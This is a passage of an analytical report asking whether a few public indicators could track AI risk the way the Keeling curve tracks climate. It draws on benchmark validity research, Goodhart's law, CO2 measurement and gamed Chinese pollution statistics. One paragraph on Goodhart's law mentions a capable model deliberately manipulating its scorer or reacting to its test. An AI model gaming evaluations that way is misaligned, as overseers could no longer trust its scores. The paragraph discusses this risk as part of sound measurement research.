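# Could a few public headline indicators track AI risk the way atmospheric CO2 tracks climate?

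## What a headline indicator is and how to judge one

A headline indicator is one of a few regularly published measures that stand for a larger problem in public debate and policy. The unemployment and inflation rates do this for the economy, and the concentration of carbon dioxide (CO2) in the air does it for climate change. Scientists have measured CO2 the same way since 1958, and anyone can look up the results. Researchers and companies publish many numbers about artificial intelligence (AI), such as the computing power that goes into new models, the models' test scores and counts of accidents, but none is an agreed measure of the risks of advanced AI in the way that CO2 is for climate change.

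Some doubt that any indicator could track AI the way atmospheric CO2 tracks climate. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) says in *Introducing the Global Pulse Indicators* that no single statistic can show whether AI is making things better or worse overall, so it surveys people about how they weigh the trade-offs. Risk is a somewhat narrower target because it doesn't have to be weighed against AI's benefits. In May 2025, Malcolm Murray wrote in his newsletter *Minimizing Uncertainty* about working toward a "key risk indicator index" for AI.

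### Indicators and composite indices

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 2008) defines an indicator as a measure, drawn from observed facts, that can show where a country or other unit stands in a given area. It also shows the direction of change when measured at regular intervals. *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* has a narrower definition that suits AI better: a set of statistics that serves as a proxy for something nobody can measure directly.

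A composite index weights several indicators and combines them into a single number. The handbook's worked example is the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, which combines eight measures, including patents per head, the spread of the internet and years of schooling. There is no objective rate for converting patents into years of schooling, so the index's builders had to choose one. They also took logarithms of the telephone and electricity measures, so that gains count for less where levels are already high.

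Statisticians have long disagreed about whether this last step is worth taking. According to the OECD handbook, "aggregators" believe that a single summary number can capture something real and that it attracts the attention of the media and hence of policymakers. "Non-aggregators" would stop at a well-chosen set of indicators because they find the weights arbitrary. The handbook does not resolve the dispute. For AI, the answer determines whether to look for one number or a handful.

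It also matters whether an indicator changes before the harm (a leading indicator) or after it (a lagging indicator). The number of people whom AI systems have hurt is a lagging indicator of AI risk. It records real harm, but in a catastrophe it would rise too late to help anyone. The computing power that companies use for training is a leading indicator, but it gives a warning only if the theory connecting it to harm is right.

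### Risk and its missing unit

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) notes that people often define risk by how likely a harmful event is and how severe it would be. Disaster researchers instead treat risk as a combination of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The hazard is what could do harm, exposure is who or what it could reach, and vulnerability is how badly they would suffer. If an AI model can find and exploit flaws in software, that ability is the hazard. The hospitals and power companies running the flawed software are the exposure, and their vulnerability depends on how fast they install fixes and whether they keep backups. The same model is a greater risk in a country where hospitals update their systems once a year than in one where they update them overnight.

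Most published numbers about AI concern the hazard. Gandhi and colleagues argue that tests of models have limited power to predict risk because they measure only this part of it. To cover the other parts, they propose tracking how quickly organisations install software fixes, the supply of cybersecurity professionals, and stockpiles of medicines against a biological attack. When they tried the scheme on Australia using public data, they could not say whether the country's readings were good enough, because they had neither a defined ideal nor comparable scores for other countries. Many of their sources were themselves rankings, and they found no cybersecurity index with usable underlying detail.

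CO2 has a natural unit, parts per million, which is a proportion of molecules, though it measures a cause of climate risk and not the risk itself. Benchmarks, the standard tests by which researchers compare AI models, have no such unit. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts them with rulers and scales because they measure abstract concepts indirectly, and those concepts have no definite metric. Risk is even harder to measure, since one could count it in expected deaths, in money or in the probability of a catastrophe, and each choice would rank the dangers differently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) examines six of these dangers, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, geopolitical risk, and a sudden or gradual loss of human control. Expected deaths would suit weapons of mass destruction reasonably well, but a gradual loss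 of control might not show up in a death toll until very late, if at all.

### Six tests

Official statisticians define the quality of data as fitness for use, which covers more than accuracy. As the OECD handbook points out, accurate data are of little use if they come too late or if users cannot get them. The European Statistics Code of Practice, which the handbook summarises, lists relevance, accuracy, timeliness, accessibility and clarity, comparability, and coherence. This section adapts that list to AI risk, with one addition, to produce six tests.

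| Test | The question for each candidate |
|---|---|
| Validity | Does the measure reflect the risk, or only something that tends to accompany it? |
| Comparability over time | Does a value today mean the same as an equal value five years ago? |
| Resistance to gaming | Can the people it judges move the number without changing what it stands for? |
| Timeliness | Does it appear soon and regularly enough for anyone to act on it? |
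| Comprehensibility | Can a non-specialist understand what a rise means? |
| Link to decisions | Would a different reading change what somebody does? |

This report adds resistance to gaming to the criteria in the official frameworks. Those frameworks ask for integrity, but by that they mean the objectivity of the statisticians, and in AI the companies being judged run many of the tests themselves. Comparability is also a bigger problem for AI indicators than usual. The handbook warns of breaks in a series when its makers change a definition or a method. Such breaks are routine with AI benchmarks because the tests become saturated, meaning that models score too high for the test to distinguish between them, and researchers replace it with a harder one.

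### Construct validity

Validity comes first in the table because meeting the other criteria doesn't help a measure that isn't valid. The technical term is construct validity, meaning how far a measure reflects what it is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where testers wanted to measure traits such as personality that nobody can observe directly. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) credits the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl with formalising it.

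Testers ask whether the tasks cover all the important parts of the concept, whether the results hold in real settings and whether the scores predict later performance. They also check that a test agrees with other tests of the same thing (convergent validity) and agrees less with tests of different things (discriminant validity). In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked these questions of 445 benchmark papers. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only about 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks.

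Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and compared the resulting rankings. Two tests of the same concept should rank the models in roughly the same order, but tests of the same safety concept often did not. The rankings from BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, were closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests, which suggests that its accuracy score may measure reasoning. BBQ is often the only bias test that companies report when they release a commercial model.

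Two tests that agree only weakly may both be sound, since, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge, they may capture different and equally legitimate meanings of a word like "bias". Weak agreement is still a problem for a headline number, because the choice of test then determines which models look safe. Desai and colleagues also cite Ren and colleagues (2024), who found that rankings on many safety benchmarks track a model's general capability. Such a "safety" score would rise every year simply because models become more capable. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) warns that severe safety problems can persist even as such scores improve.

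Indicators of catastrophic AI risk are also hard to validate, however well they are designed. The most convincing check on an indicator is whether it predicted the outcome, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to check against. The case for an indicator's validity has to rest on an argument linking what it measures to the harm.

### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

A valid measure can stop being valid once people act on it. The psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how governments evaluate their own programmes, stated this as a law in the 1970s. He wrote that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more it is subject to "corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018).

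One of Campbell's examples shows both problems. Some American police departments were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. Officers could raise it by not recording a complaint until they had solved it, which made the number unreliable. They could also offer a burglar caught in the act a lighter sentence in return for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, which corrupted the justice system as well as the number. The researcher who documented this practice believed that some of the confessions were false.

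Goodhart's law comes from central banking. Britain's monetary authorities changed their methods in 1971, and Charles Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the results "troublesome and at times unhappy". He recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that central banks were then choosing targets for the money supply, and each picked the measure of money that had tracked incomes, and hence inflation, most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that any pattern seen in past statistics is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper theory. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997) gave the best-known version in *'Improving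 ratings'*, a paper about audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The slogan omits Goodhart's point that the authority setting a target also wants it met, and may ignore manipulation of the figure by the people it regulates. A government that had promised to keep an index of AI risk below a set level would have the same incentive.

Manheim and Garrabrant separate four mechanisms that the law lumps together:

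- *Regressional*: every imperfect measure contains error, so picking high readings also picks high errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) has the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone.
- *Extremal*: at extreme values the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speeds its makers designed it for.
- *Causal*: somebody acts on the measure, and the goal does not follow. A teacher who alters the grades raises the average and teaches nobody anything.
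- *Adversarial*: other people exploit the measure for ends of their own. When the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, the story goes, people bred cobras.

All four forms can affect measures of AI risk. Like the wind gauge, a saturated test stops registering differences at the top of its range, where the most capable models are. In the adversarial form, a model deliberately manipulates its scorer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of what happens when developers train a model hard against an imperfect scorer, set this form aside because its models were too weak to do this, but expected that stronger ones might. A capable model may therefore react to its test, unlike air, which does not react to the instrument that samples it.

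### The regressional form in numbers

The regressional form deserves some arithmetic, because it needs no cheating and, as Manheim and Garrabrant stress, nobody can avoid it. They write the measure as the true value plus random noise. Suppose that the noise is independent of the true value and that both follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution. Then the best estimate of the truth is:

expected true excess = (excess of the reading over the average) × (variance of true values) ÷ (variance of true values + variance of noise)

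If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so a reading 10 points above average implies an expected true excess of 5 points, and the other 5 are expected to be noise. The expected true excess would be 8 points if the noise variance were a quarter of the true variance, and 2.5 points if it were three times the true variance.

Averaging indicators of the same true value helps if their errors are independent. If two such indicators, each as noisy as in the first case, average 10 points above normal, the expected true excess is about 6.7 points, up from 5 with one indicator. With four, it is 8. This is an argument for using a small set of indicators over a single number, but independent errors are hard to get. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same format sometimes agree more than benchmarks of the same concept do, which means that benchmarks with the same format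 share errors.

Discounting every reading by the right fraction would in principle fix the problem, but that takes an estimate of the noise, and only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Assuming a bell curve is also optimistic. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the damage depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is very large. Where very large gaps are fairly common, pushing the measure ever higher can stop helping the goal, or can set it back.

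### Three uses of an indicator

How much of this matters depends on how people use the number. Campbell observed that people in Chicago distrusted the vote count despite its many safeguards but trusted the census, which had few. He thought they were right, because votes had always decided jobs, money and power, while politicians had made little use of the census until recently.

The least demanding use of a headline indicator is to draw attention. The OECD handbook describes composite indicators as a way to start discussion and stir public interest. For this purpose, an indicator mainly needs to be timely and easy to understand, and a rough measure is good enough if it points in the right direction.

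An indicator has to meet a higher standard if it is used to inform judgement. A minister or company board weighing it alongside other evidence can allow for its faults, but only if someone has published them. Its values must also be comparable from year to year, because the usual question is whether things are worse than last year.

The most consequential use of an indicator is to trigger action automatically. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes categories of expected harm that fix in advance which safeguards and responses apply to an AI system at each level. If an indicator sorted systems into such tiers, crossing a threshold would immediately change the safeguards and responses that applied. Whether any AI measure is ready for this is disputed, and the arithmetic above shows one reason for caution. If true values and noise each have a standard deviation of 10 points,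 a system that reads exactly 10 points above average has only about a one-in-four chance of truly being at least 10 points above average. A board could take this into account, but a fixed rule can do so only if the allowance is written into it. The developer of a system just over the threshold also has a strong motive to lower the reading by whatever means is easiest, so a trigger needs both a known margin of error and an outsider to take the measurement.

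## Atmospheric CO2: why it works as an indicator and what it did not do

### Keeling's record

The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius had shown in 1896 that CO2 affects the Earth's temperature, but in the 1950s nobody had a clear picture of how much the air as a whole contained, because measurements seemed to vary with place and time. Charles David Keeling, an American chemist with a new method, wanted to measure air far from people and vegetation. As Viste recounts in *Counting his years in CO2* (2026), he installed his equipment in 1957 at a new weather observatory on Mauna Loa, a Hawaiian volcano, almost 3,400 metres above sea level.

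The record starts in March 1958. The level was then about 315 parts per million (ppm), according to Kalau's *Since 1958, instruments high on Mauna Loa have measured the carbon dioxide* (2026). The mean for October 2026 was 426.69 ppm, 1.82 ppm more than a year earlier, according to EcoPortal's *La NOAA registra un récord en el ritmo de crecimiento del CO₂* (2026), which uses data from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The daily mean for 19 November was 429.2 ppm, according to ECOticias' *CO₂ en el aire hoy, 21 de noviembre* (2026). Most of the rise between October and November is seasonal, because northern plants take up CO2 as they grow, so the reading falls every summer and climbs through the winter. A fair comparison therefore uses the same month in different years.

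Within about a decade, Keeling could show a clear upward trend. The graph, which became known as the Keeling curve, needs very little explaining. His son Ralph, who now runs the programme at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, told Viste about a college friend who saw the graph on the family table and remarked on how "clean" the data looked.

The record has had gaps. Budget cuts stopped the measurements for some months in 1964, and lava cut the observatory's road and power line in November 2022. It helps that NOAA has run its own series in parallel with the Scripps one since May 1974, according to its *Trends in CO2*. Funding is still a weak point. On the record's public website, *The Keeling Curve*, Monroe names Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, as the main supporter of the Scripps measurements. The site also links to a July 2025 opinion piece in *The Economist* about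 what the world would lose if the record ended.

### Why one station can represent the planet

CO2 stays in the atmosphere for a very long time and winds mix it around the globe, so a single well-placed station can sample emissions from many countries. The difficulty is excluding local influences. *How CO2 is Measured* (Tans and Thoning, 2008) explains how NOAA does this at Mauna Loa in Hawaii. An hour counts as "background" air only if the readings within it vary by less than 0.30 ppm and its average differs from the previous hour's by no more than 0.25 ppm. NOAA also excludes the hours from 11 am to 7 pm, when wind may carry air up from the vegetation lower on the island. In 2014, only 38% of all hours passed. NOAA publishes the other hours too, each with a code for the reason it failed, so that others can apply different rules.

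The instrument needs constant checking. It measures a reference gas once an hour, and about every two weeks the staff run five cylinders of known CO2 content through it. Every day they also measure two gases of known content as if they were unknown samples, so that a wrong reading reveals a fault. The calibration of all these cylinders traces back to 15 primary standards, which NOAA measures roughly every 18 months using pressure, temperature and volume. Tans and Thoning put the accuracy of the record at generally better than 0.2 ppm. Their best evidence is a comparison with Scripps, which uses a different analyser, its own calibration scale and its own rules for choosing background air. Between 1974 and 2019, the Scripps and NOAA monthly means differed by an average of only 0.07 ppm.

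Since 1958, scientists have measured the same quantity, molecules of CO2 per million molecules of dry air (ppm), and have calibrated each new instrument against known standards. But the measurement method has changed. In April 2019, NOAA replaced its infrared analyser with a laser instrument that works on a different principle. When NOAA moved to a revised calibration scale, it recalculated its old measurements, and values from the 1980s shifted by about 0.2 ppm. An indicator can therefore remain consistent through a change of instrument if the people who maintain it can test both instruments against the same fixed standard.

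NOAA also calculates a global average, which provides a check on whether Mauna Loa is typical. It uses remote sites at sea level and leaves out Mauna Loa because of its altitude. The average rose by 2.06 ppm during 2025, according to the NOAA text in Desdemona Despair's *Another record high for NOAA Annual Greenhouse Gas Index in 2025* (2026), while EcoPortal gives a rise of 2.23 ppm for Mauna Loa. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations' weather and climate agency, uses a wider network. Enerdata's *WMO reports record greenhouse gas concentrations in 2025* (2026) gives the WMO's global mean for 2025 as 426.8 ppm, from 179 stations, compared with NOAA's 425.62 ppm, a difference of about half a year's growth.

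Growth over a single year depends more on definitions. The WMO's figure for 2025 is 2.8 ppm, according to Xinhua's *Greenhouse gas levels reach record high in 2025* (2026). The WMO compares one year's average with the next, whereas NOAA compares the start of the year with its end, so their figures for the same year can differ and both be correct.

Atmospheric CO2 is hard to game, partly because the data don't come from the emitters' own reports. A country can misreport its emissions, but it can't change the reading on Mauna Loa except by emitting less or by taking CO2 out of the air. NOAA is a US government agency, but Scripps measures the same air independently, so tampering by either would probably show up as a gap between the two series. Countries also have less reason to game the reading because it doesn't show who emitted what. For the same reason, governments that want to hold each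 other to account have to use national emissions reports, which countries compile themselves.

### From parts per million to heat

CO2 also has a firm theoretical link to the problem it stands for. Scientists express the warming effect of a gas as radiative forcing, the change it makes to the Earth's energy balance in watts per square metre. The standard approximation for CO2 is:

forcing = 5.35 × ln(C ÷ C0)

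C is the present concentration, C0 is the starting concentration, and ln is the natural logarithm. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, recommended this formula and others in 2001, and NOAA used that set for its greenhouse gas index. Ice cores show that CO2 stayed between 270 and 280 ppm from the end of the last ice age until about 1850, so 280 ppm is the usual value for C0.

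| Concentration | Ratio to 280 ppm | Forcing (watts per square metre) |
|---|---|---|
| 315 ppm (Mauna Loa, 1958) | 1.125 | 0.63 |
| 425.6 ppm (NOAA's global mean, 2025) | 1.52 | 2.24 |
| 560 ppm (a doubling) | 2 | 3.71 |

CO2 forcing rose by about 1.6 watts per square metre in the 67 years after Keeling started measuring, more than twice as much as in the century before. Because forcing depends on the logarithm of concentration, each extra ppm adds slightly less forcing than the one before. One more ppm adds 0.019 watts per square metre at 280 ppm and 0.013 at today's level. Measurement errors have a trivial effect. An error of 0.2 ppm changes today's forcing by about a tenth of one percent, and the gap between the WMO and NOAA averages changes it by less than one percent.

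The later causal links are less certain. The IPCC's 2021 assessment put the eventual warming from a doubling of CO2 at probably between 2.5 and 4 °C, a wide range given how exactly scientists can measure CO2. The harm from a given amount of warming also depends on where people live and how well they have prepared. In the terms of the previous section, the Keeling curve measures one cause of the hazard and neither of these other factors.

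Because forcing is a common unit, climate scientists can also build a composite index without inventing weights. NOAA's *Annual Greenhouse Gas Index (AGGI)* adds up the forcing from all the long-lived greenhouse gases and divides the total by its value in 1990. It was 1.56 in 2025, meaning 56% more forcing than in 1990, and CO2 caused 81% of the increase. Physics determines how much methane produces the same forcing as a given amount of CO2, but nobody has a comparable way to convert between an AI model's skill at hacking and its skill at virology.

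### A famous curve and rising emissions

The CO2 record's effect on science and public awareness is hard to dispute, and the campaign group 350.org even took its name from a CO2 concentration. But six decades of excellent measurement were not enough to stop CO2 from rising, and its growth sped up. Xinhua's report on the WMO bulletin gives average growth of 0.8 ppm a year in the 1960s and 2.4 ppm a year between 2011 and 2020. Oceans and plants kept absorbing about half of the CO2 from fossil fuels over this period, so growth sped up mainly because people burned more of them. Emissions might have grown even faster without the measurements, but there is no way to test this.

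The Keeling curve was the evidence that there was a problem, but governments expressed their main promise as a temperature limit rather than in ppm. The United Nations climate convention of 1992 called for stabilising greenhouse gas concentrations but named no level. In 2010, governments agreed on a number and said they would try to keep warming below 2 °C. The Paris Agreement of 2015 tightened this to "well below" 2 °C and added an effort to stay within 1.5 °C. A temperature limit is probably easier to connect with heatwaves and failed harvests than a gas concentration is.

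### How educated adults misread the curve

Part of the trouble may be that people misunderstand what a rising concentration implies. The concentration is a stock, like the water in a bathtub, and emissions are the flow from the tap. Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007), in *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, tested whether 212 graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could tell the two apart. About three-fifths of the students had training in science, engineering or mathematics.

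The students read a short, non-technical account of how CO2 builds up, which gave them the facts they needed. In one version of the task, CO2 rises gradually to 400 ppm, about 8% above its level in 2000, and levels off by 2100. The students had to sketch the emissions that would produce this and the rate at which oceans and plants remove the gas. Answering correctly takes no climate science or calculus. CO2 stops rising only when emissions no longer exceed removals, just as the water in a tub stops rising only when the tap runs no faster than the drain, so the two lines have to meet by 2100. Emissions were about twice removals at the time, so they would have to fall a long way.

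About 84% of the students drew lines that broke this rule. Nearly two-thirds drew emissions staying above removals even after the concentration had levelled off, which is impossible. The typical mistake was to draw emissions in the same shape as the concentration, rising for a while and then flattening out. Sterman and Booth Sweeney suggest that such errors may help explain why many people were content to wait and see, since someone who believes stable emissions mean stable CO2 will think the problem can be fixed quickly once it gets bad. The sketches are convincing evidence of the misunderstanding, but much weaker evidence that it drives opinion on climate policy. MIT students are also not representative of the public, though it would be surprising if the public did better.

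The same confusion makes it hard to judge policy by the curve. CO2 rose by about 2.5 ppm a year over the last decade. Since about half of what people emit stays in the air, emissions must be adding about 5 ppm a year while oceans and plants remove about 2.5. If the world cut emissions by a fifth, to 4 ppm a year, and removals stayed the same, that would be an enormous achievement, but CO2 would still rise by 1.5 ppm a year and reach a new record every year.

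Even the slowdown would be hard to spot at first. The cut would take 1 ppm off the annual growth, but growth at Mauna Loa rose by 1.48 ppm in a single year, from 1.84 ppm in 2022 to 3.32 ppm in 2023, according to EcoPortal. Much of this variation is natural. El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, reduces the amount of CO2 that plants absorb, and the Met Office's *Strong El Niño drives 2027 CO₂ rise towards record levels* (2026) forecasts an unusually large rise for 2027 partly for this reason. The Mauna Loa record would therefore tell a minister very little about whether last year's policy worked.

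### The dispute over "vital signs"

In October 2014, two professors at the University of California, San Diego, argued in *Nature* that climate policy had focused on the wrong number and that governments should drop the 2 °C goal. David Victor studied international relations, and Charles Kennel had been director of Scripps, the home of the Keeling curve. They called the goal "effectively unachievable" because emissions were still rising, and they thought it was doing harm. In a passage that appears in UC San Diego's *'Ditch the 2° C Warming Goal'*, they wrote that it had "allowed politicians to pretend that they are organizing for action" and that it let governments neglect adaptation to the warming that would come anyway.

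Victor and Kennel also objected to average surface temperature as a measure, because it had barely risen since about 1998 although emissions had grown and the deep ocean had kept warming. The ocean matters because it takes up more than 90% of the excess heat, as WMO's *Using indicators to explain our changing climate to policymakers and the public* points out. Eco-Business' *Ditch UN temperature target for global warming, study says* summarises their comparison with medicine, in which a doctor checks blood pressure, heart rate and body mass as well as temperature. According to National Geographic, their vital signs for the planet included the CO2 concentration, the heat content of the oceans and temperatures at high latitudes.

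Koomey's *The Case for the 2 C Warming Limit* lists five replies that came quickly, and sides with them. According to one, summarised in InvestSMART's *Time to give up on 2 degrees?*, the target was incredibly difficult but still possible, and gave governments a useful guide. In *Limiting global warming to 2 °C*, the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf (2014) wrote that the arguments "don't hold water". Later that month he objected to ocean heat content in particular. The deep ocean responds so slowly that its heat content would keep rising for many centuries after the surface had stopped warming, so a government that did everything right would never see the number level off. Ocean heat content also has no direct connection to most of the damage people care about.

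Rahmstorf's objection is strong, but it applies to ocean heat as a target. Ocean heat content is a better measure than surface temperature of how much heat the planet is gaining because, as Victor and Kennel said, it fluctuates less from year to year. They wanted to use the same set of numbers as both measures and targets. Their timing was unlucky in citing flat surface temperatures, since Xinhua reports that by 2025 the previous 11 years had been the warmest on record. The later warming doesn't refute the point that surface temperature can mislead for a decade or more, but it also shows the danger of discarding an indicator because it has changed little for a few years. Governments kept the temperature goal and made it stricter a year after Victor and Kennel's proposal.

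### Seven indicators instead of one

Climate scientists meanwhile did for monitoring roughly what Victor and Kennel had wanted for policy. The Global Climate Observing System, an international programme that the WMO co-sponsors, keeps a list of several dozen "essential climate variables", far too many for a public summary. Trewin, Cazenave and colleagues (2021), in *Headline Indicators for Global Climate Monitoring*, describe how the WMO arrived at seven from that list:

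- global mean surface temperature
- ocean heat content
- ocean acidification
- the mass balance of glaciers, meaning how much ice they gain or lose
- the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice
- global mean sea level
- the concentration of CO2 in the atmosphere

The set isn't completely fixed. Trewin and colleagues include glaciers, while World Ocean Review lists the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets instead. The WMO publishes the latest values in its annual report on the state of the climate.

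Five criteria governed the choice, and they overlap only in part with the six tests for AI indicators.

| Criterion | What it requires | Nearest of the six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | A clear indicator of global climate change that a range of audiences can understand | Validity, comprehensibility |
| Representativeness | The indicators together give a fair picture of the changes | None |
| Traceability | An agreed, published method and data that others can check | Comparability over time |
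| Timeliness | At least one update a year, without a long delay | Timeliness |
| Data adequacy | Data that are robust and reliable enough | Validity |

Representativeness applies to the set as a whole, so a measure that meets every other criterion could still be left out in favor of one that covers something the others miss. A set of seven temperature measures would fail this criterion. The criteria do not include resistance to gaming, which climate scientists had little need to consider because no government can manipulate the sea level. They also do not require a link to decisions, which is consistent with the history of the Keeling curve, an indicator with little direct link to them.

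The seven chosen indicators don't all fully meet the criteria. Trewin and colleagues acknowledge that sea ice figures depend largely on satellites and so cover only about 40 years, that observations of ocean acidification are sparse, and that glacier data arrive a year or more late. The WMO accepted these faults to get the coverage. It also reports the seven side by side, each in its own unit, with no overall climate score. All of them describe the physical state of the planet, so they don't show how many people a flood or a heatwave will kill.

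## Two public measures that changed policy and were gamed: air-pollution readings and the Doing Business ranking

Governments have had little reason to tamper with the CO2 record, which doesn't show who emitted what. Air-pollution readings in Chinese cities and the World Bank's Doing Business ranking, by contrast, singled out particular officials and governments. Both affected policy more directly than the CO2 record has, and people falsified both.

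### The US embassy's monitor in Beijing

Shortly before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the US embassy installed an air monitor so it could advise its staff. A Twitter account posted the readings every hour and had 9,200 followers by October 2011, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Embassy air quality data undercut China's own assessments* (2011). The monitor measured PM2.5, particles no more than 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to pass from the lungs into the blood. China's official index covered only sulphur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide and the coarser PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres).

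The embassy's readings were typically higher than the official ones, which people began to doubt (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020, *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*). In July 2009, a Foreign Ministry official complained that the embassy was causing "confusion". On 19 November 2010, the reading went above 500, the top of the American scale, and the embassy's account described the air as "crazy bad" (The Christian Science Monitor, *China to US embassy*). The programmers had written that label as a joke and never expected it to appear (Hasan and Myllyvirta, *U.S. embassy AQ data halt*). Prominent people such as the property developer Pan Shiyi reposted the readings on Chinese social media (South China Morning Post).

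In late December 2011, China's environment ministry approved an air-quality standard that included PM2.5 for the first time. The government still wanted the US embassy to stop publishing its own readings, and in June 2012 a vice minister said that only the Chinese state had the authority to publish such data. The United States refused to stop, and a spokesman said that Chinese embassies were welcome to publish readings for Washington, according to AFP's *US won't stop tweeting China air quality* (2012). By 2013, the Chinese government was releasing real-time PM2.5 readings for 74 cities. Only three met the national standard, according to Tsinghua University's *When the New National Standards Meet the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026).

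The order of events suggests that the embassy's readings mattered, but the Beijing case alone isn't enough to tell how much. The Olympics had already drawn attention to the city's air, and two weeks of extreme smog in January 2013 would have put pressure on any government.

### Did publishing readings clean the air?

The US State Department later installed monitors in many other cities, which made a broader test possible. *U.S. Embassy Air-Quality Tweets Led to Global Health Benefits* (Jha and La Nauze, 2022) followed 466 cities in 136 countries, mostly poor or middle-income, from 1998 to 2019. Fifty of the cities had received an embassy monitor by 2020, in different years, so the study could compare the change in a city's pollution after its monitor arrived with the change over the same period in cities without one.

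Most of the cities had no good readings from before the monitors, so Jha and La Nauze used satellite data. Satellites measure how much sunlight the particles in the air block, and a model converts this into an estimate of PM2.5 at ground level. The researchers estimated that the monitors reduced PM2.5 by 2 to 4 micrograms per cubic metre. For the median city in 2019, they valued the resulting fall in early deaths at $127 million.

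This is good evidence, but the State Department didn't choose the cities at random. If it tended to pick cities where the government was about to act on pollution anyway, the estimate is too high. The satellite figures also depend on a model, though Jha and La Nauze repeated the analysis with a second data set. Another clue is the pay of American diplomats, who receive a supplement for hard living conditions, including bad air. According to Hasan and Myllyvirta, these payments fell in cities with monitors relative to similar cities without them, saving the median embassy about $34,000 a year, while a monitor cost less than $10,000 a year.

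The reason the air improved is less clear. In an interview with the Stanford Social Innovation Review, La Nauze mentioned implicit pressure from the US government, campaigning by residents and changes in individual behaviour as possible reasons, but the study could not separate their effects.

In March 2025, the State Department stopped sharing the data, citing a lack of funds. NPR's *Air pollution spiked after the Trump administration stopped embassy monitoring* (2026) describes a study by Zhou and colleagues at Columbia University that compared satellite measurements for 46 cities before and after the cut-off. Pollution had shown no clear trend in the previous 300 days. Three to four months after the cut-off, the satellite measure was about 30% higher, which the researchers translate into an increase of only about 4% in PM2.5. The rise was larger in cities with fewer other monitors, as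 one would expect if the loss of data caused it. Pollution then fell somewhat, and the study can't establish why it rose or fell.

The cut-off also hurt researchers. Achanta and Aung (2025), in *Air quality indicators*, report that the World Health Organization's *Bulletin* accepted their paper on air quality in Indian cities, then withdrew the acceptance because the raw data were no longer public. For some countries, the only public air data had come from a foreign ministry that could close the series at any time.

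### Blue-sky days

China's own readings had been public for years before the embassy's monitor arrived, and they affected officials' careers. The central government ranked 113 major cities on their environmental performance. A fifth of a city's grade depended on its number of "blue-sky days", days on which the official pollution index stayed below 100. As Ghanem and Zhang (2013) explain in *Effortless Perfection*, a city received all 20 points for air quality if more than 85% of days qualified and none if fewer than 30% did. In between, the formula was:

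points = 20 × (share of blue-sky days − 30%) ÷ 55%

Each extra blue-sky day was therefore worth about a tenth of a point. Cutting a day's index from 300 to 101 would have greatly improved the air but earned the city nothing, while cutting it from 101 to 99 earned the full tenth. The easiest way to get from 101 to 99 was to falsify the reading.

Ghanem and Zhang looked for signs of this in daily data from all 113 cities between 2001 and 2010. Nobody can control the air precisely, so days just above the cut-off should be about as common as days just below it. A city that closes factories or bans cars when it is short of blue-sky days will have more days below the cut-off, but the number of days at each pollution level should still change smoothly. A sudden drop at the cut-off suggests that somebody has altered the readings.

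The PM10 data contained such a drop in about half the cities. The suspicious reports were more common on days with little wind, when pollution builds up, and on days with good visibility, when residents would be less likely to question a low figure. Ghanem and Zhang describe this evidence only as consistent with manipulation, because it depends on assumptions about how the readings would look if everyone reported honestly. The embassy's data covered a different pollutant, so they couldn't settle the question.

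The same cities reported sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide under the same system as PM10, but those readings had no such drop. PM10 was nearly always the pollutant that kept a city from recording a blue-sky day, so officials had little to gain by changing the other two.

### What automation repaired

Until 2012, China's local environmental bureaus collected the readings and sent them to the central government, which didn't validate them. A bureau could leave out the most polluted hours or report a lower number. The new national network sent readings to the central government and the public in real time, and raised an alert when neighbouring stations disagreed. A daily PM10 average also now required at least 20 hours of data, up from 12, which made it harder to leave out polluted hours.

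Greenstone and colleagues studied 654 stations in 123 cities that switched to this system on known dates. The instruments for PM10 stayed the same, so unmanipulated readings should not have changed abruptly at the switch. But reported PM10 jumped by an average of 35 micrograms per cubic metre as soon as a city switched. The average afterwards was 99.5, so the old figures had left out roughly a third of the pollution. Satellite measurements did not jump on those dates.

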